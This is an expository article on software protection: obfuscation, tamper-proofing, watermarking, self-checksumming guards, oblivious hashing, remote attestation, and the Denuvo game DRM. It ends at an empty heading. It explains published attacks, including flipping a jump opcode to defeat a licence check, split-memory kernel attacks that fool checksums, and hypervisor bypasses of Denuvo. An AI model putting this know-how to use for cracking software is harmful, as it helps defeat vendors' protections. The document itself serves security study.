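# Software tamper-resistance, obfuscation and watermarking: how they work, how they fail, and what carries over to neural networks

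## Protecting software on a machine the attacker controls

Software protection is the branch of computer security that deals with programs held by people the developer does not trust. A company that sells a program gives the buyer a complete copy, which the buyer can read, alter or pass on. Three families of techniques are used to limit this. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. Tamper-proofing makes a program detect changes to itself, or stop working properly when someone changes it. Watermarking hides a message in the program that identifies its owner or, in some versions, the buyer of that copy.

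### From source code to machine code

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C, with comments and meaningful names for the program's parts. A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler first translates it into machine code, a sequence of bytes in which each short group is one instruction, such as to add two numbers, fetch a value from memory or jump to another place in the program. The compiler discards the comments, and vendors usually strip out the names as well.

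Some software ships in a more readable form. Java programs ship as bytecode, instructions for an imaginary processor that another program imitates, and web scripts ship as source text. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2024) use the same division by language to sort the field's papers in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*. Java's arrival on the web prompted much of the early research. In *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997), Collberg, Thomborson and Low warned that bytecode keeps almost all the information in the source, so a competitor could easily extract an algorithm from it. They thought stripped machine code made this difficult but never impossible.

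The attacker's tools are ordinary. A disassembler turns a program's bytes back into readable instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something close to source code. Ghidra, a free suite from the US National Security Agency, does both for Windows, Mac and Linux programs, according to the agency's flyer *GHIDRA*. A debugger works on a program while it runs. A common one, gdb, can start a program under chosen conditions, stop it at a chosen point, examine it there, and change things inside it, according to Ubuntu's manual page *gdb*. An emulator imitates a whole processor in software. The program runs as if on real hardware, while the attacker can log every instruction, save the state and return to it later, or supply a false date.

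### A licence check

*Man-At-The-End*, a university lecture (Collberg, 2014), gives the example of a trial version that should stop working after 17 August. The check takes two lines, which abort the program if today's date is later than that. Suppose the compiler turns this check into a routine that returns 1 if the licence has expired and 0 if it has not. The program compares the result with 0 and, if the two are equal, jumps over the instruction that aborts. However elaborate the routine is, its result affects the program only through that one conditional branch.

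On Intel's x86 processors, the branch can be two bytes long. The first byte gives the condition and the second the distance to jump. The *Instruction Set Reference* for these processors gives "jump if equal" the code 74 and "jump if not equal" the code 75 (in hexadecimal), which differ in a single bit. The other short jumps that test the processor's status flags are paired with their opposites in the same way. An attacker who flips this bit makes the expired copy run and the valid one abort. In Collberg's version of the attack, Bob, the customer, replaces the date test with the constant "false", so the program never aborts.

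The change is tiny, and most of Bob's work is finding where to make it. Much of software protection works by making that search longer or by making the small change have large consequences.

### The man-at-the-end attacker

Collberg uses the term "man-at-the-end attack" for cases where the person who physically holds a device attacks it by studying or altering its hardware and software. When the target is a program, the attacker has full control of the machine it runs on and can read, pause, change and copy everything in it. The attacker rarely needs to succeed at the first attempt. Collberg describes the work as a loop of analysing the program, modifying it, testing it, and starting again if the test fails.

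The name echoes the "man in the middle" of ordinary cryptography, and the difference between the two explains why encryption helps so little here. When Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, they trust each other, and the eavesdropper between them has neither the key nor access to their machines. In software protection, Bob is both the recipient and the adversary. Alice could encrypt her program, but Bob has to run it, so at some point his machine must hold both the key and the instructions in readable form. Christian Collberg and Jasvir Nagra make this argument in InformIT's *What Is Surreptitious Software?*, the first chapter of their textbook. The standard example is a player for copy-protected films, which has to contain the decryption keys that the studio wants to hide from the player's owner.

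Alice can avoid the problem in two ways. She can have the program decrypted and executed entirely inside hardware that Bob cannot open, or she can keep it on her own server and sell only its outputs. Collberg and colleagues regarded the server as the most secure option. Slow networks made it unattractive in 1997, so they also described a compromise in which the valuable part of the program runs on Alice's server and the rest on Bob's machine.

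This kind of split leaves a problem at the customer's end. Collberg uses the term "remote man-at-the-end attacks" for cases where a trusted server depends on clients that someone else controls. His examples include online games, networked medical records and smart electricity meters. He imagines a teenager with a hacked meter sending five million disconnect commands. He also gives a military example that involves no sale. In 2001 a US reconnaissance plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan after a collision, and the crew could not destroy all the equipment on board.

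### Three attacks and three defences

Bob can attack the trial program in three ways. He can study it to learn how it works, perhaps to use one of its algorithms in his own product. He can modify it, as he does when he disables the licence check. Or he can sell unmodified copies to his friends. *Watermarking, Tamper-Proofing and Obfuscation* (Collberg and Thomborson, 2000) paired each attack with a technical defence, and the 2002 journal version made the scheme standard.

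| What the attacker does | Defence | What it should achieve in the trial program |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the program (reverse engineering) | Obfuscation | Bob cannot easily find the check or follow the algorithm |
| Modifies it (tampering) | Tamper-proofing | The program fails once Bob has changed the branch |
| Copies it (piracy) | Watermarking | A pirated copy reveals its owner, or the customer who leaked it |

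Obfuscation and tamper-proofing hinder attackers. A watermark provides evidence after copying rather than preventing it, so it is useful only where the seller can act on that evidence through a court, an employer or a contract. To trace a leak, the seller needs copy-specific marks, with a different number hidden in each customer's copy.

In practice, each defence depends on the others. Bob will try to remove a watermark, so Collberg and Thomborson propose tamper-proofing code that makes the program unusable if he alters it. He will then look for the tamper-proofing code, so obfuscation has to hide it. Tamper-proofing has to detect a change and then respond to it, and Collberg explains in his lecture that the obvious way to write this, "if tampering detected, abort", adds another conditional branch that Bob can disable just as he disabled the first. Collberg therefore lists less direct responses,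 such as crashing at a random later moment or silently sending a message to the vendor.

### What a defender can hope for

Few people in the field expect these protections to hold forever. Cryptographers have proved that no general method can hide everything about every program, and practitioners had reached a similar view from experience. De Sutter (2025) writes in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* that attackers with enough time and resources always succeed against current practical protections. His stated goal is to make the attacker's return on investment negative by delaying the attack and limiting what the attacker can do with it afterwards.

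A small calculation shows what this involves. Say that Bob spends C to work out an attack, and that he can then apply it to n copies, each of which brings him v and costs him c to crack. The attack pays when

n(v − c) > C.

For the bare licence check, C is perhaps an afternoon's work and c is almost nothing, because the same changed byte fits every copy. Obfuscation and tamper-proofing raise C. Building each customer's copy differently also raises c, since a patch for one copy may not fit the next. Time affects v. Collberg and Nagra, in the chapter on InformIT, note that a computer game maker may be content with a few extra weeks without piracy, because most of the revenue comes in shortly after release. A few weeks' protection would be worthless for a secret that has to last ten years. The calculation also assumes an attacker who weighs costs and gains in money, which doesn't describe a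 hobbyist who enjoys the puzzle or a foreign intelligence service very well.

Protections also make programs slower and files larger. In *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications*, Canavese, Regano and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of protections as a game. The defender first picks a set of protections for the sensitive parts of the program, and the attacker then puts units of effort into whichever line of attack weakens those protections most. The researchers' software searches for the set with the best worst-case result, within limits on running time, memory and network traffic. Sometimes no acceptable set exists, and the user loses a feature. The researchers note, for example, that media players get only low-quality versions of films on devices that cannot support full protection.

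### Potency, resilience, stealth and cost

Collberg and two colleagues proposed three measures for comparing software protections in their 1997 paper on obfuscation, and added a fourth, stealth, a year later.

Potency is the degree to which a transformation confuses a human reader. If E(P) is the complexity of the original program under some agreed metric and E(P′) that of the transformed one, the potency is

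E(P′) / E(P) − 1,

and any value above zero counts as potent. One such metric, cyclomatic complexity, is in simple cases the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one. A function with a single decision scores 2. Add two pointless tests, "if 5 equals 2" and "if 1 is greater than 2", and it scores 4, which gives a potency of 1. On paper the function is now twice as complex, though no reader would be fooled for long and a simple tool would delete both tests at once.

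That is why the paper measures resilience, which is how well a transformation holds up against an automatic deobfuscator. Resilience combines the time a programmer needs to build such a tool with the time and memory the tool needs to run. The grades go from trivial through weak and strong to full, with a separate grade, one-way, for transformations that destroy information. Deleting variable names is one-way because nothing in the shipped program records what they were.

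Cost is the extra time and memory that the protected program uses. A transformation is *free* if it adds a constant amount, *cheap* if the added amount grows in proportion to the problem size n, *costly* if it grows as a higher power of n, and *dear* if it grows exponentially. Cost depends as much on where a transformation is applied as on the transformation itself. One added assignment takes negligible time at the top of a program but a lot of time inside its innermost loop.

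Stealth is how well the added code blends in with the code around it. A protection with high potency and resilience can still help the attacker if it looks odd enough to reveal which code is worth attacking. Canavese and colleagues address this by applying the same obfuscations to unimportant parts of the program, so that the attacker has more suspicious places to search for the licence check.

These four terms are still in common use, but their definitions have become harder to defend. De Sutter points out that the complexity metrics come from ordinary software engineering, where their validity is already in doubt, and that nobody has established what they mean for obfuscated code. It is also unclear whether to measure the vendor's source or the code that the attacker's disassembler reconstructs. Programmer effort is a poor measure once someone has published the tool and everyone else can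 download it. The term "one-way" is no longer strictly accurate either, since machine learning can now suggest useful variable names even where it cannot recover the originals.

In 2009 Nagra and Collberg called an obfuscation potent if it makes at least one analysis harder and none easier, but this definition has a problem too. In De Sutter's counterexample, two analyses reveal the same secret. Obfuscation cuts the first from 10 seconds to 5 and lengthens the second from 2 seconds to 8. The attacker's fastest option now takes 5 seconds instead of 2, so the defender is better off, yet the obfuscation is not potent under the definition because it made the first analysis easier. De Sutter prefers to measure whole attack strategies, and to separate the standard attacks that anyone would try first from special-purpose attacks on one known protection. This approach seems sounder, although it takes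 much more work than counting branches.

### Hashes, signatures and weights

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length number, and always gives the same number for the same data. A toy version in Collberg's lecture checks code by treating it as a row of 32-bit words and combining them with "exclusive or", which compares two words bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Changing the 74 in the licence check to 75 flips one bit of the result, so comparing the result with the expected value exposes the change. But if Bob also flips the same bit in another word whose value doesn't matter, the two changes cancel and the result matches again. Designers of cryptographic hash functions, such as SHA-256 with its 256-bit output, aim to make it infeasible to find any two inputs with the same hash.

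A digital signature ties a file's hash to a person. The signer computes the signature from the hash and a private key, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to verify that the signature belongs to that exact file. Collberg and colleagues suggest that Alice sign her compiled programs so that customers can tell nobody has tampered with them on the way. This works because the customer wants an honest check. It does little when the customer is the attacker. Bob cannot forge Alice's signature, but the code that verifies it runs on his machine and ends, like the licence check, in a conditional branch that he can change.

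Most of what is worth protecting in a neural network is a set of numbers called weights, not code. The network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit the training data. The result is a file of weights, billions of them in a large language model, and a short, fairly standard program that does the arithmetic. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and can change the network's behaviour by training it further without working out what each weight does. But the file contains no branch to invert, and a small change to one weight usually makes hardly any difference to the outputs, whereas one flipped bit reverses the licence check. An attacker can also reorder the units within a layer and move their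 weights with them, which leaves the network's answers the same apart from rounding but gives the file an entirely different hash.

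## Programs that check their own code

A hash exposes Bob's change to the licence check, so an obvious defence is to have the trial program compute the hash itself. The program reads its own machine code while it runs, hashes it and compares the result with an expected value. Researchers call this self-checksumming. Bob can disable a single comparison as easily as the licence check, so designers use many checks that are hard to find and hard to separate from the program's useful work.

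### Integrity verification kernels

*A Taxonomy of Software Integrity Protection Techniques* traces the research to David Aucsmith, who published *Tamper Resistant Software* in 1996. Aucsmith sorted attackers by their access to the computer: outsiders on the network, malicious programs running on it, and owners with complete control of it. He thought it impossible to stop an owner completely. He aimed to resist debuggers and similar software, up to the level of specialised hardware tools, which he considered enough for goods of low to medium value.

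David Aucsmith's design embeds a small piece of tamper-resistant code, called an integrity verification kernel, in a larger program. The kernel checks the program's digital signature and holds a secret, usually a private key split into scattered pieces. If the kernel held no secret, an attacker could replace it with a few instructions that always return the expected answer.

The kernel is divided into at least eight cells of equal size, and only the first is readable at the start. Each cell does a little work and then combines every cell in one half of the kernel's memory with a partner in the other half and a key value, using exclusive or (⊕). Suppose the next cell to run is X, its partner currently contains L and the key value is k. The protector stores X ⊕ L ⊕ k. Combining this with L and k again cancels both and leaves X, and the program jumps there. The next round scrambles the old cells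 and uncovers another. If Bob copies the memory at any one moment, he can read only a fragment of the kernel.

Each cell also adds its own contents to a running hash, which lets a later cell confirm that the earlier ones ran unaltered and in the right order. The kernel also interleaves its jobs, doing some signature checking, then some debugger detection, then more signature checking, so Bob can't let one job finish and skip another. An installer builds each copy's kernel with different keys and instruction sequences.

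Finally, the kernels check one another. A kernel in the trial program would verify that program and then call a second kernel in the "System Integrity Program", a separate program that all protected programs on the computer share. The second kernel would verify its own host program and pass the request to a third, which would report back to the first. Aucsmith reasoned that Bob would have to compromise all the protected programs to change any one of them. He reported no attempt to attack the design and wrote that only time would show whether it worked.

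Speed was a more immediate problem. Van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster (2005) point out in *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* that decryption and signature checks are slow, yet a kernel has to run often to be of much use.

### Networks of guards

Making each check lighter allowed a program to contain many more of them. Chang and Atallah scattered small pieces of code called guards through a program in *Protecting Software Code By Guards* (2001). Some guards compute a checksum of a section of code. Others overwrite code with a clean copy stored elsewhere, which removes Bob's change before it can take effect.

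Guards can protect other guards too. In one of Chang and Atallah's examples, guard G3 repairs a sensitive region before it runs, and G1 and G5 then checksum it. G2 repairs G5 before G5 runs. A repair only helps if it happens before the damaged code runs. If the guards form a cycle, every guard is protected, and an attacker has to disable all of them at once.

The paper's sample guard avoids the kind of conditional branch that was easy to invert in the licence check. It subtracts the expected checksum from the frame pointer, a processor register that the program uses to find its local variables, and then adds the guarded code to the register word by word. If the code is intact, the two operations cancel and the pointer returns to its old value. If Bob has changed the code, the pointer is wrong and the program soon reads or writes the wrong memory.

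Chang and Atallah's software automatically inserted guards into finished Windows programs. The guards averaged 75 to 78 bytes each, and 144 of them fitted into the unused space of a video converter without enlarging the file. To measure the slowdown, Chang and Atallah placed guards at random and compared running each guard every time execution reached it with running it only once.

| Program | Guards installed | Guards reached in a typical run | Slowdown, run every time | Slowdown, run once |
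|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (file compression) | 25 | 13 | 21.7% | 4.1% |
| disasm (disassembler) | 70 | 50 | 32.2% | 4.9% |
| avi2mpg (video conversion) | 136 | 12 | 5.7% | 0.7% |

The lower figures come with weaker protection, because a guard that runs once can't detect changes Bob makes to the program in memory afterwards. Most of the converter's guards never ran. The paper also gives only an informal argument for security and reports no attacks. Both researchers were affiliated with Arxan, which had licensed the technique.

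### Testers and correctors

If a program stores an expected value next to each check, Bob can search for those values. *Dynamic Self-Checking Techniques for Improved Tamper Resistance*, published at about the same time by Horne, Matheson, Sheehan and Tarjan, removes the need to store them. Its "testers" hash overlapping stretches of code, and each stretch contains a spare value, the "corrector", chosen so that the whole stretch hashes to zero.

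Three bytes are enough to show how this works. Start with zero, and for each byte add it to the running total and multiply by three. For bytes a, b and c this gives

h = 27a + 9b + 3c (mod 256),

where "mod 256" means keeping only the remainder after division by 256. Let a = 10 and c = 20 be fixed by the program, and let b be the corrector. The fixed bytes contribute 270 + 60 = 330, which leaves a remainder of 74, so 9b has to leave a remainder of 256 − 74 = 182. Since 9 × 57 = 513 leaves a remainder of 1, multiplying by 57 undoes multiplication by 9. The corrector is therefore 182 × 57 = 10,374, which leaves 134. With b = 134 the total is 270 + 1,206 + 60 = 1,536, exactly six times 256, and h is zero. If Bob changes a to 11, h becomes 27.

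Such a value always exists because the multiplier is odd, and every odd number has a multiplicative inverse modulo 256. The protector can fill in the corrector after every other byte in the stretch is final, which is convenient if each customer's copy contains a different mark.

Bob can do the same arithmetic. After changing a to 11, he can bring h back to zero by lowering the corrector to 131, or by lowering c from 20 to 11. Overlap makes this harder, because the byte he adjusts is probably in another tester's stretch too, and that tester's check will now fail. But the protection still depends on Bob not finding the testers, because the hash is linear and someone who knew all the stretches and multipliers would only have to solve a set of simultaneous equations.

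### Hashing what the code does

Every check so far reads the program's code as data. *Oblivious hashing* (Chen, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2002) proposed hashing the program's execution instead. The protector adds instructions that mix the values of chosen variables into a hash as the program computes them. If altered code computes different values, the hash changes, even though no instruction reads the code.

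Suppose a routine adds 3 to its input and doubles the result. For the input 4, its variables take the values 7 and 14. If the hash is five times the first value plus the second, it equals 49. If Bob changes the 3 to a 5, the values become 9 and 18, and the hash becomes 63. To detect the change, the program can run the routine on test inputs whose correct hash is already known, or compare its hash with that of a second copy of the routine elsewhere.

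A test input reveals a change only if it makes the program run the changed instructions and those instructions affect a hashed variable. *A Graph Game Model for Software Tamper Protection*, by Dedić, Jakubowski and Venkatesan, adds that stored answers may stand out because they look random, and that Bob may find a duplicate routine by analysing the program. However, the checking code is harder to recognise than a guard because it consists of ordinary arithmetic on ordinary variables.

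### Delayed and disguised failure

Tan, Chen and Jakubowski (2006), in *Delayed and Controlled Failures in Tamper-Resistant Software*, observed that many successful attacks on commercial systems began with the program's response to tampering, which researchers had studied much less than detection. A program that stops the moment a check fails shows Bob where the check is. Tan and colleagues instead corrupt the program's state, for example by erasing a pointer it needs later. The program then crashes only with some probability, after a delay, and in code unrelated to the check.

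A program that has been changed can also keep running but give wrong answers. *Identifying and Understanding Self-Checksumming Defenses in Software* (Qiu, Yadegari and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a routine that computes factorials. The routine normally starts from 1, but the protected version starts from 1 plus the exclusive or (XOR) of the computed and expected checksums. If the checksums match, the XOR is 0 and the routine correctly returns 24 for the factorial of 4. If they differ only in their last bit, the XOR is 1, so the routine starts from 2 and returns 48. A program can also use the checksum as the key for decrypting its next piece of code, so that if the program has been changed, that code decrypts to nonsense.

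Even a delayed crash can help an attacker find its cause. Dedić and colleagues describe an attacker who saves the program's state before a suspicious branch and then tries several paths from there. If most of them crash in the same place, the cause probably lies before the branch, so the attacker moves to an earlier point and repeats the test. A designer can make this harder by having the program respond only after several checks fail.

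These responses can also harm honest customers. Jakubowski, Saw and Venkatesan (2009), in *Tamper-Tolerant Software*, report that bugs and other accidents had set off anti-tampering measures and caused trouble for developers and users. If a failure is designed to be untraceable, the vendor's support staff presumably can't trace it either. The paper instead proposes detecting and undoing the change, much as Chang and Atallah's repair guards do.

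### A game on the program's graph

None of these designs includes an estimate of how much work Bob would need to defeat it. Dedić and colleagues tried to estimate this by treating the attack as a game. They represent the program as a graph whose n nodes are pieces of code and whose edges are possible steps from one piece to another. Some nodes contain copies of the licence check. The protector adds k tamper checks, each tied to s randomly chosen nodes. A check fails only if all s of its nodes have detected tampering, and the program crashes only when at least f checks have failed.

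At each step the attacker can let the program run, tamper with the current node, restart, or guess which s nodes form a check. A correct guess disables that check. He wins if he has tampered with every licence check on the program's path and the program still runs for a required number of steps without crashing.

The model rests on five assumptions:

- The program moves through its graph like a random walk.
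- Any small piece of code or data looks random to the attacker.
- Tampering makes the corresponding checks fail.
- Enough failed checks crash the program.
- The attacker can disable a check only by identifying all the places that start it.

The main analysis assumes that every node contains a licence check, that every node detects tampering with certainty, and that the program crashes once half of the checks have failed. If the attacker has changed a fraction μ of the nodes, each check fails with probability of about μ^s. For large s, this probability is about e⁻², or 14%, when μ is 1 − 2/s, so the program keeps running. When μ reaches 1 − 1/(2s), the probability is about e^(−1/2), or 61%, and the program crashes. The attacker therefore sees a crash only after changing nearly every node, and learns very little from it about where the checks are.

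The researchers then estimate how much work two attacks take on a program with n nodes and checks of s nodes each. In the voting attack, the attacker tampers until the program crashes, records every group of s nodes that he changed, and repeats this many times, hoping that the real checks will be recorded most often. There are n^s possible groups, and each run requires about n^s/e² updates to the table of counts. With 1,000 nodes and checks of five nodes each, the table has 10¹⁵ entries. In the intersection attack, he keeps only the nodes that he changed in every one of several crashing runs. More runs shorten the list, but they also make it less likely that any single check failed in all of them. To succeed with probability ε, he has to do at least n^s ε⁴ work. The work for both attacks grows exponentially with s.

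These lower bounds apply only to two particular strategies. Dedić and colleagues say that similar bounds hold if the attacker chooses some of the program's steps, as long as each choice depends only on the current node, but they give no details. They also call their assumptions idealisations and expect better tools to make them more realistic. The bounds depend mostly on the second assumption, that small pieces of code look random. The game also has no move for following data through the program from one instruction to the next, or for changing what the checks read, which is what the two main attacks on self-checksumming do.

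### Finding the checks

A checksum, however well hidden, has to take the program's code as input and affect what the program does. Qiu and colleagues built a tool that looks for this connection. It records every instruction the program executes, then examines the recording using taint analysis, which marks certain data and tracks where they go.

The tool first works backwards from the executed instructions to find any data that produced them, because a program may store a routine in encrypted form, checksum the encrypted version and decrypt it later. The tool then works forwards from all these locations and reports a check if a marked value influences a jump, becomes part of code that runs later, or ends up in the program's output. To avoid false alarms, it ignores checks that cover 16 bytes or fewer, but warns if the ignored regions total more than 512 bytes.

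The researchers tested the tool on seven open-source programs that contained no self-checksumming, and it raised no false alarms. They then wrote seven protected programs based on published designs, including one with 50 guards, one that used a checksum as a decryption key, and one that unpacked itself in 100 layers with 50 checks along the way. The tool found every check. It took 5 seconds for the program with one guard and just under 4 minutes for the one with 50, using 16 parallel threads. This growth is far from exponential because the method requires no guessing about which locations belong together.

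It also found that a widely used internet communication program checksummed about 90,000 bytes of its code and used the result to calculate the address of the next routine. Bob therefore had no comparison with an expected value to find.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can analyze only code that runs during the recording, and that for some guards it reported a smaller protected area than the real one. Two vendors of commercial protection refused to let the researchers test their products, one of them for fear of bad publicity, so the good results come mainly from programs the researchers wrote themselves. A check may also be hard to disable after it has been found. In programs that run on a built-in imitation processor, one physical branch may serve both the checksum and hundreds of unrelated decisions, and Bob would break them all by changing it. Oblivious hashing should escape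 this kind of search altogether because it never reads code as data.

### Deceiving the checks

The other attack leaves the checks running. It exploits an assumption that Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji identified in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*. Let D(x) be what a program gets when it reads memory address x as data, and I(x) what the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from the same address. Self-checksumming examines D(x) but the processor executes I(x), so the check is meaningful only if the two are equal.

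On most modern processors, the operating system can make the code a program reads differ from the code the processor executes. Programs use virtual addresses, which the operating system maps to physical memory in blocks called pages. Looking up this mapping takes time, so the processor keeps recent translations in a small, fast store. It usually has separate stores for instructions and data, because programs use the two in different patterns. An attacker who controls the operating system can load a different translation for the same address into each store. In the licence example, a read of the branch then returns the original byte, 74, while the processor executes 75 from the changed copy. Every guard still computes the right checksum, because it reads the original code and not the changed copy that runs.

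Wurster and colleagues built this attack on a Sun workstation by modifying the Linux kernel. They placed the changed and original pages next to each other in physical memory, so the kernel only had to add one to the page number when the translation was for data. This took six extra instructions, which ran only when the processor needed a new translation. In the journal version, van Oorschot and colleagues put the overhead at less than 0.1%. An emulator can achieve the same separation, but it is usually far too slow for a game or a video player.

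The journal version also describes a way to do this on processors that load translations without the operating system's help, including the x86 family. The modified kernel marks the protected pages as missing, so the processor reports each new access. If the reported address is that of the current instruction, the processor was fetching code, and otherwise it was reading data. The researchers had not built this variant, though they had partly built another for x86 that uses an older memory feature.

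The attack is particularly damaging because it doesn't depend on the program. Bob doesn't need to know where the guards are, how many there are or how they protect one another, and the same modified operating system kernel works against all of them. He needs full control of the operating system, but a man-at-the-end attacker has that by definition. Aucsmith's integrity verification kernels are vulnerable too, because they read the surrounding program as data to verify its signature. Van Oorschot and colleagues concluded that self-hashing is not viable where the stakes are high, but they thought that checks on intermediate results, such as oblivious hashing, would survive the attack.

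Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger replied the same year with *Strengthening Software Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code*. Their program writes a new instruction over an old one and then executes the instruction at that address. Without the attack, the new instruction runs. Under the attack, the write goes to the clean page because it is a data access, while the processor fetches from the changed page and runs the old instruction. The program can detect from the result that the two pages differ. The test added less than a microsecond to each checksum on the three processor families they tried.

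Self-modifying code restores self-checksumming only against this form of the attack. Giffin and colleagues acknowledged that emulation and specialised hardware could still defeat it, because either can keep the two views consistent whenever the program writes to its own code. It also doesn't help against Qiu and colleagues' tool, which records whatever code runs. In *Towards integral binary execution*, Jacob, Jakubowski and Venkatesan (2007) doubted that the method would remain practical, since it depends on low-level details of the processor. They preferred oblivious hashing, and built it from overlapping instructions, in which the same bytes form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading.

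### Denuvo

Denuvo, a protection system that publishers add to computer games, is a far larger test of these ideas. It ties a game to a licence for a particular machine and mixes its checks into the game's code. Publishers buy it mainly to protect a game's first weeks of sales.

In *Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games* (2025), William Volckmann estimated how much revenue games lose when their Denuvo protection is cracked. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Some were cracked almost at once and others survived for months, so he could compare how quickly sales declined with and without a crack available. Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so he estimated sales from public data such as the number of new user reviews. A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue on average. The loss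 was roughly 5% if the crack appeared after six weeks, and close to zero if it appeared after twelve.

A game that would otherwise earn $10 million would therefore lose about $2 million if it were cracked immediately. The estimate depends on how closely reviews track sales, and crackers may have first targeted games that differed from the rest in other ways. It also leaves out what publishers pay for Denuvo and any customers who avoid games that use it. Still, it suggests that a few months' protection can be worth buying, and that publishers have little financial reason to keep Denuvo in a game after the third month.

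In 2026, attackers began to bypass Denuvo with hypervisors, in some cases on the day a game was released. A hypervisor is a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system and controls what information the system gets about the hardware. The protection still runs, but the hypervisor gives it the data that a properly licensed machine would provide. As in the split-memory attack, the attacker leaves the check intact and falsifies its input. A game can include checks for a hypervisor, but van Oorschot and colleagues warned in 2005 that such contests favour attackers, who can update their tools faster than vendors can update software already sold.

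To use these bypasses, players had to switch off Windows security features that normally keep untrusted code out of the lowest levels of the system, which left their computers more exposed to malicious software. Some would presumably rather buy the game, so a bypass may reduce revenue by less than Volckmann's figure for an ordinary first-week crack. But conventional cracks, which alter the game itself and need no hypervisor, continued to appear, including those of a cracker known as "voices38".

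## Checking from outside: attestation and trusted hardware

Every check inside the trial program ends with a comparison in code that Bob controls. If the program has to report to Alice's server instead, the server makes the comparison out of Bob's reach and can withhold updates or a decryption key when the answer is wrong. Remote attestation is a protocol of this kind, in which a machine proves to a distant verifier which code it is running.

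The verifier receives only a message from Bob's machine. If the right answer were simply a hash of the program, Bob could compute it once from a clean copy and send it whenever the verifier asked. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the answer depends on the code actually running. Timing can provide this if altered code would take measurably longer to produce the right answer, but Alice must know Bob's hardware and network precisely. A chip can also sign the answer with a key that Bob's software can't read, but then Alice must trust the chip and its maker.

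### Timing the answer

SWATT, a system for small embedded devices, and Pioneer, a later one for ordinary computers, both rely on timing. The basic protocol has three steps:

1. The verifier sends a random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The device uses the challenge to generate an unpredictable sequence of memory addresses, reads each one and mixes its contents into a running checksum.
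3. The device returns the checksum. The verifier works out the correct value from its own copy of the code, and rejects an answer that is wrong or late.

A fresh challenge stops Bob from preparing the answer in advance or reusing an old one. If he has changed one word of the code and kept the original elsewhere, his checksum code can substitute the original when that word comes up. But he can't predict when that will happen because the order is unpredictable, so his code has to test every address it reads, which slows it down. A random order may miss some words, so the device makes far more reads than there are words. For n words, 2n ln n reads leave a chance of at most 1/n that at least one word goes unread. With 1,000 words, that means about 13,800 reads and at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a word.

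One extra instruction is far too quick to notice by itself. On a processor that runs a billion cycles a second, a loop of 50 cycles takes 50 billionths of a second, and an extra cycle makes it 51. After a million loops, though, the honest device answers in 50 milliseconds and the cheating one in 51, and a verifier on the same local network can measure that difference. In general, suppose the processor runs f cycles a second, cheating costs o extra cycles per loop, and Bob can save at most a seconds elsewhere. The verifier must then ask for

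n > fa / o

loops.

*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) implements such a checksum for an Intel processor. The checksum covers only a small verification routine. Once this routine has passed the test, it hashes the program the verifier wants to check, sends the hash and starts the program, with interrupts switched off so that other software can't run in between. The checksum alternates addition with exclusive or (⊕) because the order of these operations matters. For example, (5 ⊕ 3) + 1 is 7, but 5 ⊕ (3 + 1) is 1. Bob therefore can't save time by rearranging the work or splitting it between processors.

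The fastest attack Seshadri and colleagues identified resembles the split-memory attack. Bob runs altered checksum code that reads a clean copy of the routine stored elsewhere. On x86 processors, adding a fixed distance to every address takes no extra time, but it makes the reading instruction at least one byte longer. Seshadri and colleagues designed their code so that this extra length would slow Bob down. The code has four blocks and jumps between them unpredictably. Half the jumps go to a block's second instruction, which starts three bytes in. In Bob's version, the second instruction starts later, so he has to space out his blocks and convert each jump address before the jump and back afterward. The two extra instructions add an average of 0.6 cycles per loop.

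To set the number of loops, the researchers imagined an attacker who saves 0.25 milliseconds because messages travel instantly, and another 0.0016 milliseconds by loading the code into fast memory beforehand. At 2.8 billion cycles a second, the formula gives about 1.17 million loops, which they rounded up to 1.25 million and then doubled to allow for variation in the network. The honest computation then took just under 50 milliseconds, and cheating added about half a millisecond. In two-hour tests at two places on the same local network, even this imagined attacker missed the deadline every time. At one of them, the verifier also rejected 5 of 60 honest answers because the network was slower than expected.

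### What timing takes for granted

The verifier can interpret that half millisecond only if it knows the processor's model, clock speed and memory delays. Seshadri and colleagues also assumed that the machine has a single processor that nobody has sped up, and that the attacker controls all the software but does not alter the hardware. The machine must be unable to contact any other computer during the test, or it could pass the challenge to a faster one. The checksum code must also be the fastest possible, because Bob could use any time he saved with a faster version to hide his cheating. Nobody had proved that it was the fastest, and the researchers found places in their own loop where extra instructions added no running time.

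A longer computation can compensate for a slower network. If Bob could save 20 milliseconds instead of a quarter of a millisecond, the formula would call for about 93 million loops, or nearly two seconds of work. But over the internet, Alice can't stop Bob from using a second machine to help, and he can also replace the processor. Pioneer is better suited to an administrator who suspects malicious software on a nearby machine. The researchers used it to build a detector for rootkits, which hide inside the operating system, and it found every publicly known rootkit for the version of Linux they tested.

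In *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (2009), Castelluccia and colleagues presented two general attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to embedded devices. The first uses return-oriented programming, which strings together short fragments of the legitimate code so that an attacker can act without adding instructions. The malicious program moves into data memory, which the checksum doesn't cover, and returns after the check. The second compresses the legitimate program to make room for malicious code, even when a scheme has filled all spare memory with random data. If a 100-kilobyte program compresses to 80, the attacker gains 20 kilobytes and can unpack the original when the checksum code needs it.

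Castelluccia and colleagues also devised attacks on SWATT and on ICE, a related family of schemes, and ran the attacks on commercially available sensors. Other researchers disputed some of the findings, but the episode shows how much depends on device details that the verifier may not have considered. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues concluded that software-only methods lacked firm guarantees, and proposed SMART, a small hardware addition for cheap devices that lets only the attestation code read a secret key.

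### Signed code and measured boot

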